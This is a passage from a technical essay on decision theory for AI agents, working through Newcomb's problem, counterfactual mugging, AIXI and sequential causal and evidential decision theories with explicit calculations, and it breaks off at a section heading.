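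This is compatible with the view of Everitt and colleagues that the dualistic formula is incomplete for Newcomb's problem. The replacement reproduces what one-boxers and two-boxers receive, which is all the test requires. A causal theorist wants to know what a one-boxer would get by taking both boxes against the forecast. That number is in ν_π, but no deterministic policy reaches it, so it does not affect the replacement. An agent that plans with the replacement compares $990,000 with $11,000, as an evidential agent does, and the test does not determine whether it should.

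Randomising changes the result if the predictor responds to the agent's probabilities. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use a small version in which the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes with probability p. The predictor has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1, and it forecasts one-boxing with probability

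p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α).

A perfect predictor (α = 1) thus forecasts one-boxing with probability p, independently of how the agent's own coin lands. An agent with p = 0.5 that takes one box finds it full half the time, and an agent with p = 0.9 that takes one box finds it full 90% of the time. The action is the same but the percept probabilities differ, so no replacement exists. The same is true for every α above 0.5. At α = 0.5 the predictor is guessing, so the box is full half the time for every agent and a replacement exists.

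The expected reward is 10 times the forecast probability plus 1 − p. It increases with p when 10 × (2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55, the threshold Aryal and colleagues report for one-boxing to be optimal. At α = 0.55, the expected reward is 5.5 for every p. The chance of a full box still rises from 0.45 to 0.55 as p goes from 0 to 1, so the family fails the test even when the choice doesn't affect the agent's expected reward.

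The environment that works for the two deterministic policies produces the wrong histories for an agent that flips a fair coin. For α = 1, it pays $10 for one box and $1 for both, so the agent expects $5.50, the same as its average against the real predictor. But the real predictor leaves the agent with $0, $1, $10 or $11, each with probability 1/4, while this environment never pays $0 or $11.

The average is wrong in other problems too. In Death in Damascus, which Bell and colleagues take from Gibbard and Harper, Death has decided to wait in the city where he expects the agent to be, and the agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Meeting Death is worth 0 and escaping him is worth 10. Either deterministic policy gets 0, so an environment built from those two would give 0 in both cities. But an agent that decides by a fair coin gets 5 on average if Death can predict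 only its probabilities.

Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. An ordinary Markov decision process can model those versions, which agrees with the test. Bell and colleagues think the version in which the predictor forecasts the agent's action probabilities is more realistic for AI systems, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, and someone with its source code can still work out the distribution it draws from.

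### The transparent box

Now let both boxes be transparent. The agent walks up to them, sees whether the second box holds the million, and then takes one box or both. The predictor has filled the second box if and only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full. A deterministic policy needs an answer for each sight, so there are four of them, shown here with a predictor that makes no errors:

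| If the box is full | If the box is empty | What the agent sees | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | Empty | $0 |
| Two-box | Two-box | Empty | $1,000 |

All four policies start from an empty history and take the same first action, walking up to the boxes. Two of them then see a full box and two see an empty one. The family fails the test at the first percept, because that percept depends on a choice the agent has not yet made.

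Suppose an agent still plans with a single chronological environment, in which the opaque box is full with some probability q. If it sees a full box, it compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking only the opaque one. If it sees an empty box, it compares $1,000 with nothing. It takes both boxes in either case, whatever q is, which is the policy in the last row of the table. In a variant that Everitt and colleagues call Newcomb with Looking, the agent can first choose whether to look into the opaque box. Different decision theories assign different values to looking.

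The transparent box resembles the environment in which the first percept copies the second action, but it does not have the same defect, because the predictor's rule refers to what the agent would do on seeing a full box, which every policy specifies. The rule that the box is full if and only if the agent will in fact one-box does have the defect. An agent with the policy in the third row two-boxes when the box is full and one-boxes when it is empty, so the predictor can't follow the rule in either case. The rule therefore assigns no environment to this policy, and it does not define a policy-dependent environment unless the predictor may sometimes be wrong.

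### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor flips a fair coin and shows the agent the result. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows these rules from the start.

A policy that pays on tails and one that refuses both see heads with probability 1/2, and on heads neither has anything to decide. They then have the same history and the same (trivial) action, yet the first gets $10,000 and the second gets nothing, so this environment also fails the test. This time the reward depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed tails, not on a later choice, since an agent that sees heads will never face the request.

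Before the coin lands, the policy of paying has an expected value of 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After tails, a chronological environment can only give −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, so an agent that uses the planning formula will refuse. The rigged button machine has the same structure.

### Predictors that look at the program

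All these predictors respond to the agent's policy, meaning what it does or would do after each history. A predictor with access to the agent's source code could respond to other things. For example, an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma might stay silent only if the agent's program is identical to its own, character for character. Adding a comment to a matching program would make this opponent confess, even though the agent would still behave the same after every possible history.

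The map from π to ν_π cannot describe this opponent, because two programs with the same policy can face different environments. Describing the opponent would require a map from programs to environments. Choosing a better policy does not help an agent against a predictor that rewards, say, short programs or a certain programming language. Aryal and colleagues avoid the problem in their implementation by passing the environment only the agent's policy and action. A theorist can also recover a policy-dependent environment by fixing one program for each policy in advance.

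### What a single policy can find out

Whatever the predictor does, the data from one fixed policy π always fit some chronological environment, so no amount of experience under a single policy can show that the chronological condition is false. If the policy-dependent environment is given, ν_π is such an environment, since it is chronological and generated the data. The claim also holds without that assumption because, as Everitt and colleagues observe, any probability distribution over histories splits into factors for the actions and factors for the percepts. The percept factors define an environment wherever the histories have positive probability, and the rest can be defined arbitrarily.

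An agent that plays Newcomb's problem every day and always takes both boxes gets $1,000 each time. One hypothesis that fits is that the opaque box is always empty, so one-boxing would yield nothing. Another is that the contents match the choice, so one-boxing would yield $1,000,000. Both hypotheses assign probability 1 to every percept the agent receives, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights. If the agent starts out thinking the first hypothesis is 5,000 times as probable as the second, it will still think so after a thousand days.

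The first hypothesis is correct about the environment the agent is in. If π always two-boxes, the predictor leaves the box empty, and one-boxing yields nothing in ν_π. The agent's mistake is using ν_π to predict what would happen under policies other than π, because an agent that always one-boxed would be in a different environment.

### Would AIXI take one box?

AIXI uses the same mixture of environments to compute the value of every action, so it must also predict the results of actions it does not take. Contributors to an online forum have argued at length about whether it would one-box in Newcomb's problem.

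Those who expect AIXI to two-box argue from the order of events. The agent has plenty of evidence that the world follows physical laws and that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. It should therefore give most weight to programs that simulate such a world. AIXI feeds both actions into each of these programs, and in each of them two-boxing pays $1,000 more. A program in which the action determines the contents needs a rule beyond its physics, which makes it longer and less probable. The predictor can follow this argument without computing AIXI, which no computer can do, and so it leaves the box empty. On this view, AIXI makes the same mistake as a causal agent because it cannot represent its action and the forecast as two results of one formula.

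The other side replies that AIXI's hypotheses are programs that produce percepts and need not simulate physics. The agent learns the contents of the box only after it acts, so a program need not fix them until it has read the action. A program could also guess that the box is full and run forever without output if the agent then takes both boxes. Such a program defines a legitimate semimeasure that gives one-boxing $1,000,000 and two-boxing no reward, and the added condition lengthens the program by a fixed number of bits. If the agent is convinced that it faces Newcomb's problem, then by definition most of its weight is on programs in which the payoff matches the choice. They add that in repeated play even a simple learner would discover that one-boxing pays.

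Some of the disagreement came from a misreading. One participant thought AIXI's programs generate both the actions and the percepts, which would make an action evidence about which program is running. In Hutter's definition, the actions are inputs to the programs.

By the test, AIXI can represent the ordinary problem, so the claim that it cannot is false. AIXI is deterministic, and a single chronological environment gives every deterministic policy the correct percepts. That environment is computable and short, so it is in AIXI's class. Whether AIXI one-boxes still depends on the weights it gives the environments in that class.

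Suppose only three hypotheses matter: the box is full whatever the agent does, it is empty whatever the agent does, or its contents match the choice. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in the first two cases, and one-boxing pays $999,000 more in the third. The agent therefore one-boxes if the third hypothesis has a weight above 0.001, however the remaining weight is divided between the other two. For a single game, the matching program can be only about ten bits longer than its rivals before AIXI switches to two-boxing. Whether the program's additional rule takes more than ten bits to encode depends on the universal machine, which Hutter's definition leaves open, and on what the agent has already seen, so neither camp can establish its answer for AIXI in general.

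Repetition favors one-boxing if the agent has tried both actions. If the predictor was right every time, a program that fixes the contents without reading the action must contain the correct list of contents or generate it some other way. An irregular list adds about one bit per round to the program's length, so the program that matches the contents to the action soon outweighs it. Simple learners seem to manage this too. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that basic algorithms, trained on a robot version of Newcomb's problem, learned the action with the highest expected utility. An agent that has only ever two-boxed has no irregular list to explain, so its weights don't change. It might still try one-boxing once if enough rounds remain. With only the "always empty" and "matching" hypotheses left and a thousand rounds to go, a weight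 of about one in a million on "matching" is enough to justify giving up $1,000 to test it.

One contributor also argued that two identical AIXI agents would defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An identical opponent makes the same move as the agent, so a one-line environment in which the opponent copies the agent's move reproduces every outcome. This environment is simple even though the real opponent is uncomputable. The issue is again how much weight AIXI gives it.

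The case that AIXI takes both boxes is stronger when the agent sees what is in the box before choosing, because no chronological environment gives the right percepts for all four policies. Once AIXI has seen the million, a program in which the money vanishes when the agent takes both boxes would contradict everything else AIXI knows about money in boxes. AIXI would therefore most likely take both, and a predictor who foresees this will have shown it an empty box. AIXI would also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, because it has already seen how the coin landed.

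### Opponents who learn

A predictor need not violate the chronological condition. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, study environments whose observations depend in any way at all, including randomly, on past observations and actions. An opponent at rock-paper-scissors who counts the agent's previous moves and plays against the most frequent one belongs to this class. So does an opponent who trains a neural network on those moves. Such opponents may forecast very well, but they respond to the history, and two policies with the same history get the same response. (This does not make them easy to learn about. Ryabko and Hutter have to impose further conditions on a class of environments before they can show that some agent attains the best long-run reward in all of them.)

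Suppose two opponents both know that the agent plays rock 60% of the time. The first inferred this from a hundred earlier rounds and is part of a chronological environment. The second ran a copy of the agent's program a hundred times before the match. Those runs are not in the history, so this opponent can respond differently, starting in the first round, to policies that play rock at different rates, which the condition rules out.

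Environments that contain other players with fixed policies also satisfy the condition, even if those players have private information. Suppose the opponent holds cards that the agent cannot see. The probability of any full course of the game contains the factors π(a_i | h_i) for the agent's own choices, and each of these depends only on what the agent has seen. The factors are therefore the same for every hand the opponent might hold, so they cancel when one calculates the probability of the next percept given h_t and a_t, and the result does not depend on π. This argument fails if the opponent chooses its policy after learning the agent's, as in a Stackelberg game, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Bell and colleagues point out that a game-theoretic follower gives the best response, whereas an environment in their model can respond to the policy in any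 way, which suits people who don't calculate a best response.

### Governments and the public

Economists who hoped to plan policy with optimal control theory encountered the same limit in the 1970s. The theory picks the best decision at each moment, given the current state and assuming that later decisions will be chosen the same way. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) state that this is appropriate when current outcomes and the movement of the system's state depend only on current and past policy decisions and on the current state. This is the chronological condition with the government as the agent. They argue that an economy rarely satisfies it, because people act now on what they expect the government to do later.

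One of their examples is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, but once houses stand on the plain, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. People would not build if they knew the government would never protect them, but they know that it will, so they build and the army's engineers put up the dams and levees. A government that always protects houses and one that never does have the same record before the first house goes up, but only the first then sees houses built. This is the same structure as the transparent box. The government that never protects houses gets the better outcome, and it never has to leave a house unprotected because nobody builds one.

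For two periods, Kydland and Prescott calculate what control theory leaves out. Let g_1 and g_2 be the government's decisions, x_1 and x_2 the public's, and S the social objective. The public's decisions are given by functions X_1 and X_2 of the government's decisions and its own earlier ones. When the government comes to choose g_2, it takes x_1 as given. The best plan made in advance would add the term

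(∂S/∂x_1 + ∂S/∂x_2 × ∂X_2/∂x_1) × ∂X_1/∂g_2.

The last factor measures how much the public changes its first decision in anticipation of the government's second decision, and the bracket measures what that change is worth. Choosing step by step is optimal only if one of these is zero. In a chronological environment the last factor is always zero, which fits Hutter's proof that an agent in such an environment loses nothing by deciding step by step.

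Inflation is their main example. Unemployment equals a natural rate u* plus λ times the difference between expected and actual inflation, so inflation lowers unemployment only if it comes as a surprise. Suppose λ is 1/2 and the government minimises unemployment plus one eighth of the square of inflation, both in percentage points. The government's best choice is then 2% inflation, whatever people expect. People foresee this and expect 2%, so unemployment stays at u*. A firm commitment to zero inflation would also leave unemployment at u*, but without the inflation. However, if the public expects zero inflation, a surprise of 2% lowers unemployment by one point and adds only half a point to the inflation term, so the government is tempted to break the commitment. According to the background paper to the 2004 Nobel Prize, which the two economists shared, this problem of time consistency is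 the key insight of their article.

Kydland and Prescott acknowledge that the case depends on how people form expectations. If expectations followed past prices mechanically, control theory would be the right tool, and the public would be like the opponent who counts past moves. They find this implausible because a change of administration affects expectations at once, before the new government has built up a record, and because private agents know something about the government's objectives. Whether people's forecasts were fully rational was still open to debate in 1977, and tests had given conflicting results. The argument holds even if they were not, because partial predictability is enough, just as any accuracy above one half was enough for the predictor in the small version of Newcomb's problem.

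## Sequential causal and evidential decision theory

As applied to Newcomb's problem, causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) cover one choice and one payoff. An agent that can inspect the box before it chooses, or a government that makes decisions every year, needs a rule for a series of choices. Everitt and colleagues worked out such rules in the paper that supplied the three-variable model of Newcomb's problem. They found one natural way to extend CDT to many steps and two natural ways to extend EDT.

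### A model that includes the agent

In place of an environment ν, Everitt and colleagues use a model μ that gives probabilities to everything: the hidden state s, the agent's own actions and the percepts. It factors as

μ(s, a_1, e_1, …, a_t, e_t) = μ(s) × product over i of μ(a_i | s, h_i) × μ(e_i | s, h_i, a_i).

The paper requires the factors to follow the causal order, in which the hidden state can influence every action and percept, and each action or percept can influence everything after it.

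The factor μ(a_i | s, h_i) is the agent's model of itself. In Newcomb's problem, it assigns probability 0.99 to one-boxing when the box is full. This model differs from the agent's actual policy, which is deterministic, because μ must give every action a positive probability after every possible history, as in the one-shot model. In the notes to the code that accompanies the paper, Leike and Everitt add that an agent that knew its next action could decide to do something else, which leads to a paradox.

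Everitt and colleagues accept the mismatch. An environment that contains the agent may alter the agent's program, and the agent will then not do what it planned. However, they assume that μ is accurate in the respects that matter, because they study planning, not learning. The agent has one given model rather than a mixture of hypotheses.

### Three value functions

The agent lives for m steps and cares about the sum of the utilities u(e_1) + … + u(e_m). The value of taking action a_t after history h_t is an average over the next percept:

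V(h_t, a_t) = sum over e_t of p(e_t) × (u(e_t) + V(h_(t+1), π(h_(t+1)))),

and V is zero after step m. The theories differ in the probability p(e_t):

| Theory | p(e_t) | Treatment of the agent's own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential action-evidential decision theory (SAEDT) | μ(e_t given h_t, a_t) | The next action is evidence |
| Sequential policy-evidential decision theory (SPEDT) | μ(e_t given h_t, π_(t:m)) | The next action and the rest of the policy are evidence |
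| Sequential causal decision theory (SCDT) | μ(e_t given h_t, do(a_t)) | The next action is an intervention |

Here π_(t:m) is the event that the agent's actions from step t to step m are the ones π prescribes. To condition on it, the agent keeps the histories whose actions match π, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities. The finite lifetime matters because an infinite sequence of matching actions would typically have probability zero.

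All three theories treat past actions as evidence about the hidden state and require the policy to be time consistent, meaning that at every later history the agent still prefers the action the policy prescribes. An agent can violate this requirement if it counts only rewards within a window that moves forward with time. Suppose an agent may take a prize once, the prize is worth 1 at the first step, 2 at the second, 3 at the third and so on, and the agent counts only the current step and the next one. At step 1 it plans to take the prize at step 2. At step 2 it also counts step 3, where the prize is worth more, so it waits again, and it never takes the prize. A fixed lifetime prevents this.

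SAEDT and SCDT are time consistent without further conditions. Their probabilities p(e_t) depend only on the history and the current action, so the product of these probabilities is an ordinary chronological environment, where deciding step by step is as good as committing to a policy in advance. An SPEDT agent's probabilities also depend on its planned later actions, so conditioning turns μ into a family of environments, one for each policy. The policy with the highest value at the start may then be one the agent would abandon halfway.

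### Future actions as news

CDT does not split in two as EDT does. Proposition 7 in the paper proves that an agent intervening on its next action and one intervening on its whole policy assign the same probability to the next percept. Intervening on an action cuts it off from its causes, so planning a future action gives the agent no evidence about the present. In the proof, intervening on all the actions from step t to step m deletes every factor μ(a_i | s, h_i) for those steps. For each hidden state, this leaves μ(s | h_t) multiplied by the percept factors. Summing over the future percepts, starting with the last, turns each of their factors into 1, so the only percept factor left is the one for e_t. The chronological condition requires percepts to sum out in the same way.

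Proposition 10 expands the three probabilities over the hidden state:

- SAEDT: sum over s of μ(s | h_t, a_t) × μ(e_t | s, h_t, a_t)
- SPEDT: sum over s of μ(s | h_t, π_(t:m)) × μ(e_t | s, h_t, π_(t:m))
- SCDT: sum over s of μ(s | h_t) × μ(e_t | s, h_t, a_t)

SAEDT and SCDT differ only in the weight they give each hidden state, so they agree when only one hidden state is possible. SPEDT also differs from them in the other factor, and it can disagree with them even when the agent knows the hidden state.

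In the fair button machine, suppose there is no hidden state, and the agent's model of itself gives green a probability of 0.9 after a payment and 0.5 after a blank. The best policy presses red, then green after a payment and red after a blank. Under the agent's model of itself, a history matches this policy with probability 0.9 if it starts with a payment and 0.5 if it starts with a blank. Conditioning on a match therefore raises the probability of a first payment from 0.5 to 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. As a result, an SPEDT agent expects a total reward of 1.46 from this policy, although its true expected reward is 1.25.

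Everitt and colleagues consider a related worry, that an SPEDT agent might plan some very improbable action in case of rain in order to make rain less likely. They answer that most such policies are not time consistent, because once it rains the improbable action is usually not the best. Requiring time consistency therefore rules out most deliberate manipulation, but it does not help with the button machine, where the policy is time consistent and the agent is still too optimistic about the first press.

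### Looking into the box

In Newcomb with Looking, the agent first decides whether to look into the opaque box and then takes one box or both. The model gives the box a probability of 1/2 of being full, and says that looking is equally likely in either case. The predictor's error is 0.01 as before, whether or not the agent has looked. There are six policies, with these values in dollars:

| Policy | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
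|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then two-box | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, one-box only if the box is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, one-box only if the box is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Don't look, one-box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

An SAEDT agent that plans to look conditions only on the act of looking, which is no evidence about the box's contents. It expects to see a full box half the time, so it values one-boxing afterwards at 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000. An SPEDT agent also conditions on its later one-boxing. The histories that match "look, then one-box" have weights 0.5 × 0.99 with a full box and 0.5 × 0.01 with an empty one, so the agent assigns probability 0.99 to a full box and values the policy at $990,000.

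The SPEDT agent still cannot adopt that policy. Once it has looked, it knows the hidden state, so its action is no longer evidence about that state, and it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000 whatever it has seen. The only time-consistent policy that includes looking is to look and then take both boxes, so both kinds of evidential agent leave the box closed and take only that box. SCDT takes both boxes whether or not it looks, and is indifferent to looking.

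An SAEDT agent would pay up to $489,000 to avoid learning what is in the box, and an SPEDT agent up to $979,000. Paying so much to stay ignorant is strange, but both agents would do it because knowing would lead them to two-box, which the predictor punishes. The prices differ because the SAEDT agent thinks it would find a full box half the time, even though it knows it would then two-box. SPEDT's estimate of $11,000 for looking is more realistic, given a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

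The policy of one-boxing only if the box is full is worth $500,500 to all three agents. With the transparent boxes described earlier, the same policy earns $1,000,000. The values differ because μ models the predictor as a correlation between the hidden state and the action, and the probability of a full box before any conditioning is the same for every policy. If an agent one-boxes exactly when the box is full, a prediction of either action would come true, so the correlation favours neither.

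### Paying for a contract

In Newcomb with Precommitment, the agent can sign a contract before the predictor makes its forecast. Signing costs $300,000 and requires the agent to pay $2,000 if it two-boxes. In the model, the predictor knows about the contract and always fills the box of an agent that signs. After signing, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $999,000.

An SCDT agent values signing and then one-boxing at $700,000, signing and then two-boxing at $699,000, and refusing at $501,000 at most, so it signs. An evidential agent expects to one-box without a contract and values refusing at $990,000, so it refuses and keeps its money. The SCDT agent signs only because the contract comes before the prediction and can influence it. It would see no reason to sign after the prediction.

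The SCDT agent's estimate of $501,000 depends on its prior of 1/2 that the box is full. An agent that refuses the contract and then two-boxes gets $11,000 on average if the predictor errs 1% of the time. SCDT would pay up to $499,000 for the contract, whereas an agent that treated its own two-boxing as evidence about the prediction would pay up to $989,000. At a price of $600,000, SCDT refuses and gets $11,000 on average, although signing would have left it with $400,000. The model does not specify how an agent should learn what kind of agent it is, and SCDT ignores the most relevant evidence, its own upcoming choice.

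### The kitten and the doctor

The problem that favours causal reasoning is a version of the smoking case in which a parasite makes its hosts both ill and fond of cats. The utilities are unchanged, at −10 for illness and 1 for petting a kitten. Half of all agents are infected, and 80% of infected agents pet a kitten, compared with 20% of healthy ones. An evidential agent again abstains, while under CDT petting has a value of −4 and not petting has a value of −5.

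In the sequential version, the agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes the parasite. If an infected agent stays away, it falls ill at once with probability 0.8 and meets a kitten with probability 0.2. A healthy agent that stays away always meets a kitten. An infected agent that meets a kitten falls ill afterwards.

Seeing the doctor is worth −4 under every theory. An SAEDT agent that stays away expects to fall ill at once with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it meets a kitten and doesn't pet it, it has two pieces of evidence that it is healthy, and the probability of infection is

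(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/21.

Staying away is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −30/7, or about −4.29, and the agent goes to the doctor. An SCDT agent also goes. Leike and Everitt's code gives staying away a value of −4.4 for an SCDT agent that pets the kitten and −5 for one that doesn't.

The SPEDT agent conditions on never petting. Here the policy covers two steps, so the model adds a meaningless second choice for an agent that has already fallen ill, between two empty actions with probability 1/2 each. The weights of the matching histories are 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for falling ill at once, 0.02 for an infected agent that leaves the kitten alone, and 0.4 for a healthy one that does. These add up to 0.62, so the agent falls ill at once with probability 10/31, and staying away is worth

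(10/31) × (−10) + (21/31) × (−10/21) = −110/31,

or about −3.55. The SPEDT agent stays at home. (The appendix to the paper prints 20/31 for the probability of falling ill at one point and uses 10/31 in the final sum, which is right. It also has the agent reason from the fact that it "would pet" the cat, where the argument needs the opposite.)

The calculation doesn't support Everitt and colleagues' explanation of the difference, which is that an SPEDT agent knows it would not pet a kitten, takes this as a sign of health, and sees less need for a doctor. The agent stays at home because the empty choice halves the weight of the histories in which it falls ill. If an ill agent has only one empty action available, with probability 1, the weight of falling ill is 0.4 out of 0.82. Staying away is then worth −210/41, or about −5.12, and the SPEDT agent goes to the doctor as well. The decision changes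 when the probability of the matching empty action passes about 0.62, although that action has no effect.

### What an agent does and what it would do

The problem is the event π_(t:m), which contains the histories in which the agent's actual actions match the policy. A history in which the agent falls ill before meeting a kitten does not show how it would have treated one. Discarding the histories with petting therefore leaves all the histories of early illness in place, and the probability of falling ill at once rises from 0.4 to 20/41. If the agent could condition on its disposition never to pet, the probability of infection would drop from 0.5 to 0.2, and staying at home would be worth −2. The authors describe this reasoning, and it gives their verdict by a wide margin, but Definition 4, which defines SPEDT, does not express it.

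The same gap appears in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the predictor expects payment with probability 1/2, and the agent's model links the forecast to the agent's response to tails with an error of 0.01. The agent makes no decision on heads, so all histories with heads match the policy of paying, and they have weight 1/2. The matching histories with tails have weight 1/4, because the agent pays in only half of the histories with tails. The predictor pays on heads with probability 1/2 under either policy, because the agent's behavior after heads gives no evidence of whether it would have paid on tails. Paying is therefore worth 2/3 × $5,000 − 1/3 × $100 = $3,300, and refusing is worth about $3,333.

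So SPEDT recommends refusing even before the coin lands, although an agent disposed to pay gets $4,900 on average from this predictor and one disposed to refuse gets $50. A time-consistent SPEDT agent would refuse after seeing tails anyway, but here it rejects the policy of paying from the start. Everitt and colleagues describe SPEDT as running "thought-experiments" about situations that mostly never arise. But to do that, the agent would need the policy itself as a variable in its model, where the predictor can respond to it. SPEDT's model includes only the actions that the policy produces.

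### What the modeller calls hidden

Everitt and colleagues themselves point out a different weakness of SCDT. Suppose the hidden state is removed from the model of Newcomb's problem, so that the agent one-boxes with probability 1/2 and a one-boxer then finds a million with probability 0.99. Given the history, every action and percept has the same probability as before. SAEDT and SPEDT use only these probabilities, so their choices stay the same. SCDT now has no hidden fact to hold fixed, so it values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, and it one-boxes.

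A causal theorist can object that the second model is false, because the predictor filled the box before the choice, while a model without a hidden state leaves the contents open until afterwards. The paper requires μ to reflect the real causal order, so the objection is fair if one knows that order. It is less helpful to an agent that has to learn μ from its own history of actions and percepts, because the two models predict all such histories equally well. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the modeller has to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state and which is chance in the environment, and that a general principle for deciding this was still missing.

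SCDT also behaves oddly over several steps, which their examples do not show. Suppose the agent chooses its boxes at step 1 but receives the money at step 2, after some unimportant action. SCDT treats past actions as evidence, so at step 2 the weight on a full box is 0.99 after one-boxing and 0.01 after two-boxing. The recursion passes these values back to step 1, where one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The same agent therefore two-boxes if the money arrives immediately but one-boxes if it arrives a step later, even though the causes are the same.

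Intervening on both actions at once, with the hidden state's probability held at 1/2, would give the usual $500,000 and $501,000. Proposition 7 doesn't rule out the difference, because it concerns only the next percept. In each of the paper's sequential examples, the first action is equally likely in every hidden state, so it gives no evidence about the hidden state and the problem doesn't appear.

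Philosophers make a similar criticism of causal decision theory in general. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, observes that CDT ignores what an option indicates about things it doesn't cause, but that this evidence becomes relevant to later decisions once the agent has chosen. He argues that CDT therefore makes a guaranteed loss in some sequences of choices, and concludes that the theory is wrong. SCDT's recursion avoids the loss in some of these sequences because it evaluates later payoffs with the beliefs the agent will have by then, but this also means that it no longer treats later payoffs causally.

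### Who ends up richer

Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by "whether you win", meaning whether you get the most utility, even if that involves decisions that look crazy. In Newcomb's problem the winning agent one-boxes. If it has the option of looking, it doesn't mind looking and still one-boxes. In both versions of the toxoplasmosis problem the winning agent pets the kitten. SCDT falls short in the Newcomb problems and the evidential theories fall short in the toxoplasmosis problems, so they consider neither CDT nor EDT the final answer.

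The standard is attractive, but they apply it in two different ways. In Newcomb's problem they compare agents, and one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers. With the kitten, they compare actions for an agent whose infection is already settled. Comparing agents there would give −2 for those who leave the kitten alone and −7 for those who pet it. Comparing actions in Newcomb's problem, with the state already settled, would give $1,000 more for two-boxing. Using the first method in both problems therefore gives EDT's answers, and using the second gives CDT's.

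These verdicts are consistent if we judge a way of deciding by giving it to the agent and running the situation again. A predictor who studies the agent would notice the replacement and fill the box differently, whereas the parasite would infect half of the agents as before. Under this test one-boxing wins, and so does petting, which gets −4 against −5. But the model μ is not enough to tell which problem is which. In both, a hidden state with probability 1/2 is correlated with the action and affects the payoff, and the factors μ(s), μ(a | s) and μ(e | s, a) don't determine whether a new policy would leave μ(s) unchanged. To declare a winner, we also have to know how the world responds to a change of policy, which is the information that a policy-dependent environment ν_π contains.

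"Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory" (2015) calls an agent physicalistic if it takes itself to be part of the world. It concedes that neither type of agent is fully physicalistic, because neither models the environment as containing itself. If an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent with the same source code, the opponent defects if and only if the agent does. This connection is logical, not causal, so a model built on causal graphs cannot represent it. The paper names two theories meant to handle such cases, timeless and updateless decision theory, but says that neither had yet been explicitly formalised.

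Everitt returned to the question in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023). The paper starts from the observation that taking an action may make an agent see itself as a certain type of person, and may change how it thinks others see it. Mechanised graphs add a node for the rule behind each variable, so they can distinguish an action from the decision rule that produces it. The paper uses them to characterise EDT, CDT and functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure occurs.

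### An agent that knows its own inclinations

Defenders of EDT have a reply to the kitten problem, usually called the tickle defence, that doesn't need a new theory. The parasite presumably makes its hosts pet kittens by giving them an urge to do so. An agent that pays attention to itself notices the urge before it acts, so petting the kitten gives it no further evidence that it has the parasite.

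Suppose 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones feel the urge, and the parasite influences the choice only through that urge. An agent that feels the urge is infected with probability 0.8 whatever it does next. Petting the kitten is then worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and leaving it alone is worth −8. For an agent without the urge, petting is worth −1 and leaving the kitten alone is worth −2. The evidential agent therefore pets the kitten in both cases, as the causal agent does.

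Proposition 10 formalizes the reply. If the history includes a report of the urge, μ(a_t | s, h_t) no longer depends on s, so μ(s | h_t, a_t) equals μ(s | h_t) by Bayes' rule. SAEDT and SCDT then use the same beliefs and recommend the same action. Everitt and colleagues' model allows such a percept, but their examples don't include one.

Another version of the reply is that the figures of 80% and 20% presumably describe agents that follow their impulses. An evidential agent that consistently applies its theory treats kittens the same way whether or not it is infected, so an accurate model of that agent contains no correlation between infection and petting, and EDT recommends petting. This holds even though every action must have a positive probability, provided the agent's occasional slips are equally common with and without infection. Everitt and colleagues assume that μ is accurate in the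 ways relevant to the agent, and on this view the kitten problem violates that assumption.

How widely the defence applies depends on how much an agent can know about itself. A parasite might affect the muscles, or the deliberation itself, without producing a noticeable urge, and then the action would still give the agent new evidence about whether it has the parasite. Philosophers have disputed since the 1980s whether deliberation reliably makes EDT and CDT agree.

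This reasoning also has a drawback in Newcomb's problem. If the agent can detect in itself whatever the predictor detected, its choice gives it no further evidence about the box's contents, so an evidential agent two-boxes for the extra $1,000. An evidential agent one-boxes only if the predictor knows something the agent doesn't yet know when it chooses. This is plausible for a program whose source code somebody has run in advance, since a program generally learns the result of its own deliberation only by finishing it. But an agent with excellent self-knowledge would choose correctly in the kitten case and still end up with less money when facing predictors, much like a causal agent.

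### Planning the next step or the whole future

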